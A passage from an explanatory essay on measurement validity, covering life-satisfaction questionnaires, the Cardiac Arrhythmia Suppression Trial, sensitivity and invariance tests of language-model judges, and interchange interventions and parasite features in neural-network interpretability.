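Both methods easily beat size alone, so the other subtasks contain useful information that size doesn't. The difference between the two methods is much less certain. The structured model had the smaller test error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but 70% of its total advantage came from one puzzle about the order of events. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.637 for the difference, but he treats the two sets of errors as separate samples. Comparing them subtask by subtask suits the design better and gives about 0.18. Neither figure supports the abstract's claim that the structured model generalises more accurately.

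Even if one set of capability scores had predicted much better than the other, that would not have justified calling a factor "reasoning".

### Accurate predictions from the wrong model

More data can fix overfitting, but not a model that leaves out something important or has the wrong form. Steinhardt distinguishes these two problems in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*. If some setting of a model's parameters matches the true distribution of the data, the model is well specified, and maximising predictive accuracy will find the right setting given enough data and some technical conditions. If no setting matches, the best predictor may assign the wrong values to the parameters or to a latent variable, however much data there is.

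One of his examples is a straight line fitted to a curve. Suppose y = x², and a researcher observes values of x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line has a slope of 1 and accounts for 94% of the variance in y, and it will do just as well on new data from the same range. But between 2 and 3, the best line has a slope of 5. At x = 3, the first line predicts 2.8, while the true value is 9. No single slope is correct, because the best slope depends on the range the researcher happens to observe.

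The problem is easier to overlook when the target is a latent variable, because the variable may have a true value even though the model is wrong. Steinhardt considers an economist who infers how much people value different drinks from what they buy. People want cold drinks on warm days, but the economist has no record of the temperature. If the data include the time of purchase, the fitted model might represent people as preferring cold drinks in the afternoon. It would predict sales well as long as afternoons stayed warmer than mornings, but the latent variable labelled "utility" would misrepresent what people like.

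Steinhardt proposes to judge a latent variable by how well it predicts across a wide variety of situations, including ones that researchers create. Cool afternoons, for example, would expose the economist's mistake. He admits that a variable could pass this test and still not match reality, and that researchers usually can't observe all the situations that matter. The proposal is still a good reason to prefer a test on a new domain to a larger sample from the old one.

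In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) examines disagreement between models that predict equally well. She trained two linear models to infer air temperature from overlapping sets of humidity and chemical sensors, then tested them on data from a later period. The models had similar average errors, similarly accurate uncertainty estimates and similar tolerance of added noise, but the gap between their readings changed systematically with the temperature.

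She also proposes a requirement of measurement stability. Models produced by equally legitimate ways of carrying out the same procedure should give approximately the same reading for the same observation. When they don't, she concludes that the measurement is not well defined and that researchers should treat the outputs only as useful proxies.

That conclusion is too strong for temperature. A thermometer supplied the true values, so a researcher can measure each model's error. Accuracy also limits how much two models can disagree. If each has a typical (root mean square) error of one degree, their typical disagreement can't exceed two degrees. Life satisfaction has no such reference, so comparing several equally good models may be one of the few ways to notice a problem. But agreement between them wouldn't show that they capture life satisfaction, because every version of the questionnaire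 could measure mood.

### When prediction is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model captures a property. Žliobaitė accepts that models that fail her requirement may be excellent for prediction, ranking or supporting decisions. In 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for models that predicted the structures of proteins far better than earlier methods. A biologist who needs a structure can use such a model without deciding whether its internal variables represent anything.

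Even then, the score has to reflect what the user cares about. WeatherBench is a public comparison of weather forecasting models. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a government can rely on it to choose a model only if the scores reflect the consequences of the decisions that follow. A model with the smallest average error might still miss the rare storms that a city needs to be warned about.

Interpretationism offers a bolder defence of prediction as a test for belief. Smolin and Wilder quote the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who describe it as the view that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. On this view, having a belief consists in being successfully predicted in this way, so there is no further hidden state that the test could miss. An interpretationist could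 ask whether "the model's own belief" and "its estimate of what an expert would think" ever lead to different actions, and would see no difference between the two if they never do.

The definition depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently well". Smolin and Wilder found that predictability rises gradually from weak models to strong ones, with no obvious point at which belief begins. Sixteen answers about one patient are also a narrow range of actions from which to attribute a belief, so interpretationists have as much reason as anyone to want tests in new domains. Critics can also reject the definition altogether. A huge table of stored answers could produce the same outputs as a thoughtful doctor, and many people would deny that the table believed anything. Smolin and Wilder take no side, and acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models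 have beliefs.

Interpretationism is of little help to the psychologist. She defines life satisfaction and current mood as different properties, even if they predict the same answer to item 4. An interpretationist could agree, because the two lead people to act differently in other situations. For instance, someone in a bad mood might still turn down the chance of a different life.

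## What can interventions show that prediction cannot?

So far the psychologist has only recorded people's answers. If people with high scores live longer, she can use the scores to predict who will live longest, but at least three explanations remain. Satisfaction might protect people's health, good health might make people satisfied, or money might improve both. Her predictions for similar people would be equally accurate in all three cases. Only the first explanation implies that making people more satisfied would help them live longer.

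The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(y | x) is the probability of an outcome among people who happen to have x, while P(y | do(x)) is its probability if someone brings x about. Researchers can estimate the first from passive data alone. To estimate the second from the same data, they need many assumptions about what causes what, and a randomised experiment makes most of those assumptions unnecessary.

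### Extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start too early in the lower chambers of the heart. *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?* reports that 26% of patients had ten or more of these beats an hour, and that these patients were 2.6 times as likely as the others to die within a year. The extra beats still predicted death after the researchers adjusted for other risk factors. Drugs could control about 90% of these arrhythmias.

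*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide, two drugs for irregular heartbeats. Some of them had more dangerous arrhythmias, but many doctors also prescribed the drugs for extra beats that caused few symptoms, because suppressing the beats seemed the obvious thing to do.

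Extra heartbeats could predict death without causing it. For example, in an invented group of 200 patients, heart damage causes both the extra beats and death, and the beats themselves do no harm.

| Heart damage | Patients | Patients with frequent extra beats | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 80 | 15% |
| Mild | 100 | 20 | 5% |

Doctors should expect 13 deaths among the 100 patients with frequent extra beats (80 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.05) and 7 among the other 100. The beats would predict death just as well in a new group, but a drug that only stopped them would save nobody. Researchers could discover this from passive data if they had measured the damage accurately, but they can't adjust for a cause that nobody recorded.

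The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing arrhythmias saves lives. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), patients had to have survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and have at least six extra beats an hour. The investigators excluded people whose arrhythmias made them faint. The average age was 61, and 18% were women.

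By March 1989, the investigators had tried up to three drugs on each of 2,309 patients, and at least one drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (*Preliminary report*, 1989). They then randomly assigned these 1,727 patients to the active drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors who was getting which. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already responded to a drug as intended. The table shows the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

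| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6–4.5) |
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7–8.5) |

The investigators stopped giving both drugs. Journal Watch reports that in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

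*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators continued with the third drug, moricizine, and changed the protocol to recruit patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias. This second trial also ended early, because too many patients on moricizine died in the first 14 days. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports that over the longer term, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of an arrhythmia. Chance could easily produce that difference.

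Without random assignment, doctors might have wrongly concluded that the drugs helped patients live longer. They could have compared patients whose extra heartbeats disappeared on the drugs with patients whose extra heartbeats persisted. If extra beats that respond easily to a drug are a sign of a healthier heart, the first group would have lived longer even if the drugs were harming everyone.

The trial showed how these drugs affected these patients. Because the drugs do more than suppress the extra beats, it did not establish that the beats are harmless. Maloney lists several possible side effects, including worse heart failure and new arrhythmias that can kill. Suppressing the beats might have prevented some harm while the side effects caused more. He also notes that beta blockers, another class of heart drug, improve survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing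 extra beats.

Doctors had been using the number of extra heartbeats as an indicator of danger. It was a good indicator until a drug acted on the beats directly, after which a low count no longer meant that the patient was safe.

### Two checks

A psychologist can use interventions to check a questionnaire in two ways. In a sensitivity check, she changes the target property and sees whether the scores change. In an invariance check, she changes something irrelevant and sees whether the scores stay the same.

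The cheerful film is an invariance check because it is meant to change only mood. For a sensitivity check, she needs something that changes people's judgement of their lives. Suppose a charity has too few homes for the families on its waiting list and allocates them by lottery. She could give the questionnaire to adults in both the winning and losing families six months later, when the excitement of moving has worn off. If the new homes have made people more satisfied with their lives, the winners should have higher scores. This tests the causal definition of validity more directly, because that definition requires variations in the attribute to cause variations in the scores.

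A researcher testing a questionnaire needs both a sensitivity check, that scores change when the property changes, and an invariance check, that they stay the same when only something irrelevant changes, such as mood. A questionnaire on which everybody scores 4 would pass any invariance check, and one on which scores rise after any pleasant event would pass the sensitivity check. She also needs evidence that each intervention worked. If a film meant to change people's mood only bored them, she couldn't judge from unchanged scores whether mood affects the answers.

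### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade the output of another. Most research on judges' reliability has tested invariance, for instance whether a verdict changes when a response gets longer or its formatting changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both checks on seven judges. The target property was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence allows.

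If J(x) is the judge's verdict on a text x, and Tx is the text after an edit T, their two measures are

S = P[J(x) = J(Tx)] for edits that should not change the verdict

R = P[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)] for edits that should

S is invariance and R is sensitivity. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Chen and colleagues report both S and R because averaging them would give each of these useless judges a score of 0.5.

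Two kinds of edits made claims overreach. Scope edits made a claim cover more cases, for instance by changing "some" to "all". Strength edits made a claim more definite about the same cases, for instance by deleting "may". The irrelevant edits changed formatting, style or the order of clauses.

| Edit | Type | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | Scope | 44.5% |
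| Extend the claim to a neighbouring domain | Scope | 44.5% |
| Turn one observation into a general rule | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Delete the conditions of the finding | Strength | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Strength | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Strength | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | Irrelevant | 8.4% |
| Change the style | Irrelevant | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | Irrelevant | 2.9% |

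Chen and colleagues had people decide which edits should change the verdict, because another language model might have shared a blind spot with the models being tested. Three people compared 478 pairs of texts without knowing which version was the edited one. An edit counted only if most of them agreed that it had the intended effect, and a type of edit counted only if they agreed with one another at least 75% of the time. This left 246 of the 288 edits to scope and strength and 96 of the 190 irrelevant edits.

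Two types of supposedly irrelevant edit failed this test, and both made the text longer. At first, the model that wrote the edits padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. Chen and colleagues filtered these out, but the readers still disagreed. One thought that describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it, and the other two mostly didn't. The researchers dropped both types, so their invariance figure doesn't cover length, one of the best-known sources of bias in judges.

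The average S was 0.945 and the average R was 0.319. S was high by design, because Chen and colleagues chose the cutoffs for turning each judge's numerical grades into verdicts so that S would be at least 0.90. The main finding is the low R, which shows how little sensitivity the judges had at those cutoffs. They changed their verdicts about six times as often after a relevant edit as after an irrelevant one, so they responded to the right property to some extent, but they missed about two-thirds of the relevant changes.

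The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56% of the changes, and the least sensitive, Llama 4 Scout, caught 9%. Claude Haiku's grades were also unstable, and its agreement with itself was only 0.41 when it graded the same text again. Noise could therefore explain some of the 56%. The invariance check was needed to tell how much, because noise would also have changed the judge's verdicts after irrelevant edits, and those verdicts changed only about 8% of the time.

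On average, the judges caught 38% of changes in scope and 26% of changes in strength. All seven judges caught a larger share of the changes in scope, although for one the gap was almost zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that judges notice when a claim covers more cases but often miss it when a claim becomes more definite. The evidence for this grouping is weaker than for the gap, because judges noticed deleted conditions more often than two of the four changes in scope. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping the seven edits another way accounts for more of the variation (50% against 40%). They also state in their abstract that asking for accuracy affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but they had not yet run the experiment to test this.

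All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so the results may not hold for the most capable ones. The method matters more here, because ordinary validation could easily have missed the problem. Developers usually check a judge by measuring how often it picks the response that existing labels mark as better. On four public sets of labels, Chen and colleagues' predictors, which used only surface features such as length and punctuation, picked that response 55–67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On one of these sets, RewardBench, choosing the shorter response was right 59.7% of the time. A judge could therefore match many of the labels without assessing quality. Such a judge would have more trouble with the edits to scope and strength, which typically changed a text's length by only about 5%.

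### What a treatment should do to each item

Chen and colleagues could ask people whether an edit had changed the claim, but the psychologist can't ask anyone whether a treatment has changed η. However, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt prove that if anything outside the questionnaire can be connected to the answers only through η, a treatment must affect the items in fixed proportions.

The basic factor model, x_i = λ_i η + ε_i, describes only how the items relate to η. The structural model adds that outside causes affect the items only through η, and that the items have no effects of their own. This implies that any outside variable is independent of the items given η. Researchers often fit the basic model and then write as if they had established the structural one.

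Suppose the psychologist randomly assigns people to a treatment (T = 1) or to no treatment (T = 0). The proof takes four steps.

1. Among people with the same η, treated and untreated people give the same average answer to item i, namely λ_i η.
2. Averaging over everyone in each group gives E(x_i | T = 1) = λ_i E(η | T = 1) and E(x_i | T = 0) = λ_i E(η | T = 0).
3. Subtracting the second from the first gives the treatment's effect on the item, which is λ_i times its effect on η.
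4. Dividing by the loading gives the effect on η, which must be the same whichever item she started from.

So for any two items i and j,

[E(x_i | T = 1) − E(x_i | T = 0)] / λ_i = [E(x_j | T = 1) − E(x_j | T = 0)] / λ_j

η has dropped out, and the psychologist can estimate everything that remains. The table compares a treatment that raises η by 0.5 with one that affects only item 1. For instance, a course might teach people to repeat a slogan that closely resembles "All in all, my life is going well".

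| Item | Loading | Effect when η rises by 0.5 | Effect divided by loading | Effect of the slogan | Effect divided by loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | 0.375 | | 0.375 | |

If the psychologist looked only at mean scores, she would conclude that the two treatments worked equally well. But the answers to individual items show that the slogan did not act through η. The basic model could still have fitted perfectly before the treatment, because it does not describe what else affects the answers.

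A treatment like this can also ruin the basic model's fit later. Suppose half the population takes up a habit that raises their answers to items 1 and 2 by one point on the standardised scale and has no other effect. The correlation between those two items rises from 0.72 to about 0.78, because some people have the habit and others don't, while their correlations with items 3 and 4 fall. In the tetrad test, one product becomes 0.33 and the other two become 0.24. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out that this can't happen if the structural model is true, since any new treatment would then act through η.

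The test needs a large sample. Suppose a treatment raises each of the four items by 0.375, which is inconsistent with the loadings. With 200 people in each group, the psychologist would detect the discrepancy only about a quarter of the time, even if she knew the loadings exactly. Passing the test in a small trial is therefore weak evidence for the structural model.

### Life satisfaction and mortality

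The proof works for any variable T that is connected to the items only through η, whether or not T is a treatment. T can even be something that happens after people fill in the questionnaire, such as death. If the structural model is true, the differences in average answers to the items between people who later died and people who survived must also be proportional to the loadings, even if age or illness explains the whole association between satisfaction and death.

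VanderWeele and Vansteelandt used this to test the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Kim and colleagues (2020) had followed 12,998 people in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. People in the top third of life satisfaction were 0.74 times as likely to die within four years as people in the bottom third, after adjustment for many other factors. But the association differed between the scale's items.

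| Item | Relative risk of death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| In most ways my life is close to my ideal | 0.75 (0.61–0.91) |
| The conditions of my life are excellent | 0.79 (0.66–0.95) |
| I am satisfied with my life | 0.72 (0.62–0.84) |
| So far I have gotten the important things I want in life | 0.85 (0.73–0.99) |
| If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |

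People who had few regrets were about as likely to die as everyone else. This pattern alone doesn't test the structural model, because an item with a low loading should be more weakly associated with mortality. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt therefore estimated the loadings and compared the answers of people who died with those of survivors, using complete records from 12,135 people. Their test statistic was 57.25. If the structural model were true, the statistic would average 4 and reach 57.25 in only about one sample in 90 billion.

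That test could give a false alarm if the errors of two items were correlated, because the estimated loadings would then be wrong. They designed a second test that needs no loadings. It checks whether the differences between groups of people keep the same proportions across the items, which requires at least three groups. For example, if item 1 differs twice as much as item 5 between the first two groups, it should also differ twice as much between the first and third. They divided 10,362 people into four groups according to whether they had died and whether they had exercised at least once a week. The test statistic was 141.73, but it would average 8 if the proportions were the same.

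This is strong evidence against the strict structural model for this scale. A test on more than 10,000 people can reject a model over a trivial discrepancy, but the difference between the regret item and the others doesn't look trivial. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt conclude that the scale doesn't measure a single variable that is connected to everything else in a uniform way. They don't think researchers should abandon it, because an average of several aspects of satisfaction can still be useful. Without the regret item, the remaining four might have more similar associations with mortality, but they could still differ for another outcome.

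The rejection doesn't show what went wrong. Ticking a box on a form surely doesn't prolong anyone's life, but the items may reflect different aspects of satisfaction, only some of which are related to health. Older people may also answer the question about regret differently from equally satisfied younger people. Because older people are more likely to die, this alone would make the proportions fail. The proof also assumes that answers rise linearly with η. If many people already choose 7 on one item, greater satisfaction can't raise their answers to it any further, and the proportions could fail even though nothing bypasses η.

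Random assignment would rule out the explanation about age, because treated and untreated people would be about equally old. If the proportions did not hold in a large trial, the psychologist would know that the treatment had caused the uneven changes. She would still have to find out whether it had bypassed η or pushed some answers to the end of the scale.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt recommend that researchers keep examining items one at a time until a scale has passed such tests for many treatments and outcomes. This standard is demanding, but examining the items takes little work once researchers have the data, and a mean score can hide the fact that a treatment affected only one item.

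### Creating known differences

The proportionality test compares items with one another, but the psychologist may also want to compare whole questionnaires to choose the best. Dominik Bach and colleagues have proposed doing this with calibration experiments, in which researchers create differences in a property and see which measure recovers them most accurately.

In research on fear, for example, an experimenter repeatedly shows people two pictures and follows only one with a mild electric shock. People should come to fear that picture more than the other. The experimenter can then record sweating, pupil size and heart rate, and see which best distinguishes the two pictures. Bach and colleagues call the correlation between the intended and measured values retrodictive validity, because the measure has to recover a difference that the experimenter has already created.

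The charity's lottery could serve the same purpose. Suppose half the people in the study get a new home, which raises their life satisfaction by 0.5 standard deviations and leaves their mood unchanged. The psychologist tries three questionnaires with the same four loadings. She doesn't know that η is life satisfaction in the first, the earlier blend of satisfaction and mood in the second, and mood in the third. She also tries item 4 of the first questionnaire on its own. If a score shifts by d standard deviations, its correlation with the intended difference is d / √(d² + 4).

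| Score | Reliability | Shift (d) | Correlation with the intended difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire about satisfaction | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Item 4 of that questionnaire | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Questionnaire about the blend | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Questionnaire about mood | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |

The three questionnaires are equally reliable and would fit the one-factor model equally well, but their results in the experiment differ. Even one noisy item about the right property does slightly better than a reliable questionnaire about the blend. The correlations are low because satisfaction varies widely among people whether or not they have a new home, so the psychologist would need a large study to rank the scores with confidence.

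She needs good reason to believe that the homes raise satisfaction more than they raise anything else the questionnaires might measure. If moving house had lifted people's mood by 0.5 and not changed their view of their lives, the mood questionnaire would have ranked first. She doesn't need to know exactly how much the homes raise satisfaction. If the effect varies from person to person, and this variation is unrelated to the errors in the scores, every correlation falls by about the same factor and the ranking stays the same.

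### When an intervention changes several things

Most interventions change several things, as the heart drugs did, and philosophers call such interventions fat-handed. A new home might improve people's mood as well as their satisfaction, and a cheerful film might remind them of what is good in their lives. The psychologist can act on η only through people's circumstances, whereas researchers can change a neural network's activations directly.

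The proportionality test can show that a treatment bypassed η, but passing it doesn't establish which property η is. If η is the blend, it rises by 0.6 times the change in satisfaction plus 0.8 times the change in mood. A treatment that raises satisfaction by 0.5 and mood by 0.25 raises η by 0.5, and so does one that leaves satisfaction alone and raises mood by 0.625. In both cases, the four items rise by 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. They would rise by the same amounts if η were mood alone and a film raised mood by 0.5.

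Several interventions with different side effects are more informative than one. If scores rise after people get new homes but stay the same after a film that clearly lifts their mood, mood is a poor explanation of the rise. The psychologist should then look for a rival property that the homes would change and the film wouldn't, such as gratitude. People who have just received a home may feel that they ought to sound satisfied. She could test this by having someone with no connection to the charity hand out the questionnaire, and by entering some of the families who lost the draw in a second lottery for a gift that makes people grateful without changing how they live.

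## What changes when researchers can intervene inside a neural network?

Researchers have much better access to a neural network than a psychologist has to volunteers' minds. They can record all of its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), replace any of them, and let the network continue from there. They can also rerun the same input without the earlier run affecting the result. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares this to having free experimental access to a brain, limited only by the computation required.

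Researchers who can read and change a network's activations still need a hypothesis about how those activations relate to the property they want to measure, much as a psychologist needs one about how a person's satisfaction relates to their answers. One layer of a language model has thousands of unlabeled activations, and a property such as the model's belief about a patient may depend on many of them at once.

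### Reading a property is not enough

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If a probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use that information.

Suppose a tiny network reads two whole numbers and outputs "yes" if both are even or both are odd. Let P be +1 if the first number is even and −1 if it is odd, and let Q be the same for the second number. The network has three activations:

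- h_1 = P + Q
- h_2 = P − Q
- h_3 = +1 if the first number is above 5, and −1 otherwise

The network outputs "yes" if h_1 is further from zero than h_2, and "no" otherwise. A probe using h_3 could predict with perfect accuracy whether the first number is above 5. But nothing later in the network depends on h_3, so replacing its value would never change the output.

Geiger and colleagues adopt three requirements for saying that an internal state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first requirement. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends following a probe with an intervention.

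### Swapping states between inputs

An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's state on one input, called the base, with the corresponding part of its state on another input, called the source.

1. **Choose a causal model.** The researcher hypothesises that the network works out P and Q separately and outputs "yes" if they are equal.
2. **Choose a map from activations to variables.** She proposes that P = (h_1 + h_2)/2 and Q = (h_1 − h_2)/2.
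3. **Run both inputs.** The base is 3 and 8, so P = −1, Q = +1, h_1 = 0 and h_2 = −2, and the output is "no". The source is 4 and 5, so P = +1, Q = −1, h_1 = 0 and h_2 = 2.
4. **Swap.** She gives the base the source's value of P, keeps Q at +1 and converts back to activations. Now h_1 = 2 and h_2 = 0, so the network outputs "yes".
5. **Compare.** The causal model also gives "yes" when P and Q are both +1, so the two agree.

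She repeats this for many pairs of inputs. The share of pairs that agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, which is 100% here. If she had assumed that h_1 alone stored P, the swap in this example would have changed nothing, because h_1 is 0 for both inputs. Over all 16 combinations of odd and even numbers in the base and source, swapping only h_1 gives the right output in eight, which is no better than guessing.

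The successful map is a rotation of h_1 and h_2, apart from scale. When the psychologist rotated her two latent variables, every version fitted equally well, but here the researcher can test one rotation against another by changing the variables and observing the effects.

In a real network, a researcher wouldn't know the right map in advance. A common method, distributed alignment search, starts with an arbitrary map and adjusts it so that the network's outputs after swaps agree with the causal model's as often as possible. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (both pairs match, or neither does). No sets of individual neurons corresponded to the network's judgements about whether each pair matched, but a rotation revealed both judgements.

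### A map for any causal model

Because the computer looks for a map that makes the swaps succeed, a flexible enough map might make almost any causal model succeed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a suitable map exists for any network and any causal model that meet five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list never ends;
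- every layer keeps different inputs distinct;
- in every layer, some state leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the model's variables in the right order;
- the network already solves the task.

The map must be reversible so that researchers can convert back to activations after a swap, but it can otherwise be as complicated as they like. A swap usually produces a combination of values that no real input would produce. An unrestricted map can assign each such combination to an internal state that leads to the output the causal model requires. The result resembles Suppes and Zanotti's hidden variable, which always exists because nothing restricts what it can be.

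The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, since they don't solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues tested some. The first was a small network for the task with two pairs of objects. Its connections were still random, yet with their most flexible map the swaps gave the right output over 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The researchers then used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their causal model had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, swaps succeeded 100% of the time in untrained models of every size. They also succeeded to some extent in the two smallest models after full training, even though those models never learned the task.

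An untrained network has no method for working out who received the mango, so the perfect score was evidence of the map's flexibility rather than of how the network worked. The map had learned to read the order of the names from one state and construct another state that produced the right name.

Flexible maps didn't always succeed. In the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the network copies the first object and uses it later. Accuracy stayed near 50% even with a non-linear map. Their further experiments suggest that the map was too small, because the activations did seem to identify the first object. A search can therefore fail because the map is too limited, even when the network contains the relevant information.

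### Can simpler maps be trusted?

One remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, a linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But some networks may store a property in a way that no linear map can find. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly, although they knew of no causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model.

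Linear maps can also give false positives. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tested the absurd hypothesis that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, with "is" for a man and "are" for a woman. Suppose one activation, g, is −2 for a man and +2 for a woman, and has no effect on the verb. A second activation, n, produces "is" when negative and "are" when positive. Both subjects are singular, so n = −1 for each. A researcher maps these activations to u = (g + n)/2 and w = (g − n)/2, then replaces the man's u with the woman's. This changes n from −1 to +1, so the model produces "are", as the hypothesis predicts, even though g has no effect on the verb.

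| State | g | n | u | w | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man" | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| Source: "The woman" | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | are |

The verb changes as the false hypothesis predicts. The reverse swap gives n = −3 and "is", as the hypothesis also predicts. Yet the network never uses gender to choose the verb. The map has joined a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature.

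They found such a feature in a version of Pythia with about a billion parameters. They used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone.

The hypothesis about gender is not believable, but the second case is more plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B has an internal variable for the carry, replacing that variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to produce this effect reliably, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

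Deleting the two directions this map found lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of directions left it at 99.1% on average. Since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits require a carry, deleting the model's only record of the carry should have caused far more mistakes. The model could have compensated for the deletion, and it might represent the carry elsewhere, perhaps non-linearly. But the successful swaps were poor evidence that the model used these two directions to carry.

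Makelov and colleagues had described a similar illusion in 2024, which combined a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may include some directions that later layers ignore, so a swap that uses them isn't necessarily misleading. That is a fair objection to a blanket rule against such directions, but it doesn't resolve the case of gender and verbs, where the two properties are unrelated.

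### Baselines and new inputs

A score means more if researchers know what score they would get from a network without the property. *Measurement Validity*, an online specification for interpretability research last updated in May 2026, requires researchers to repeat the test on an untrained network of the same design, and to repeat it with random vectors in place of the relevant activations. They should also report how accuracy changes as the map becomes more restricted.

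On one benchmark for locating causal variables, the specification gives a random baseline of about 10–15% and best results of 86–95% from distributed alignment search. That gap is informative, whereas if an untrained network scores 100%, as the untrained Pythia models did, no trained network can do better and the test is useless. The specification's general requirement is a score more than 0.10 above the random baseline. This threshold is a convention, like the cutoffs for RMSEA and CFI.

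Comparing a trained model with an untrained one may not expose a parasite feature. Training gives a language model a direction that controls verbs, so the false hypothesis about gender could score much higher in the trained model. Researchers would also need to delete the direction, as in the addition experiment, or test hypotheses they know to be false.

The specification also requires researchers to evaluate a map on different inputs from those used to find it. This prevents the simplest overfitting, but the 2025 experiments used held-out inputs and flexible maps still passed on untrained networks. The maps failed only when the test sentences contained names absent from training.

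Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem about unrestricted maps but still say that the network implements the causal model in such cases, because the map lets researchers control the network exactly as the model predicts. They add that such a claim can be true without explaining much. Researchers usually want to know what a network will do on new inputs or after further training, and a contrived map won't help with that.

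Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If she has learned a general method, and can tell up from down, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. Similarly, a language model that can tell whether a price lies between two others should still succeed when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which locating causal variables with linear maps helped predict how models would respond to such variations.

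This definition of implementation is so broad that it hardly distinguishes one network from another. But requiring a map to work on new kinds of input is a good idea under any definition, and it makes the interventional check depend partly on prediction.

### An audit of ten papers

These problems matter less if researchers state what a successful intervention is supposed to rule out. *Position* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) examined whether ten interpretability papers stated their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result supports a particular causal claim. One assumption behind a swap is that it doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. One assumption behind distributed alignment search is that the search finds a genuine correspondence and not an artefact.

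| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper have a section on identification assumptions, or discuss them in part? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it include a test that could show the claim to be false? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it treat a good score as causal support without separately stating the assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two papers that clearly separated scores from assumptions were both mainly about how such scores can mislead. Lin and Liu sum up their complaint as "Validation is not identification." They ask researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy behind it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed.

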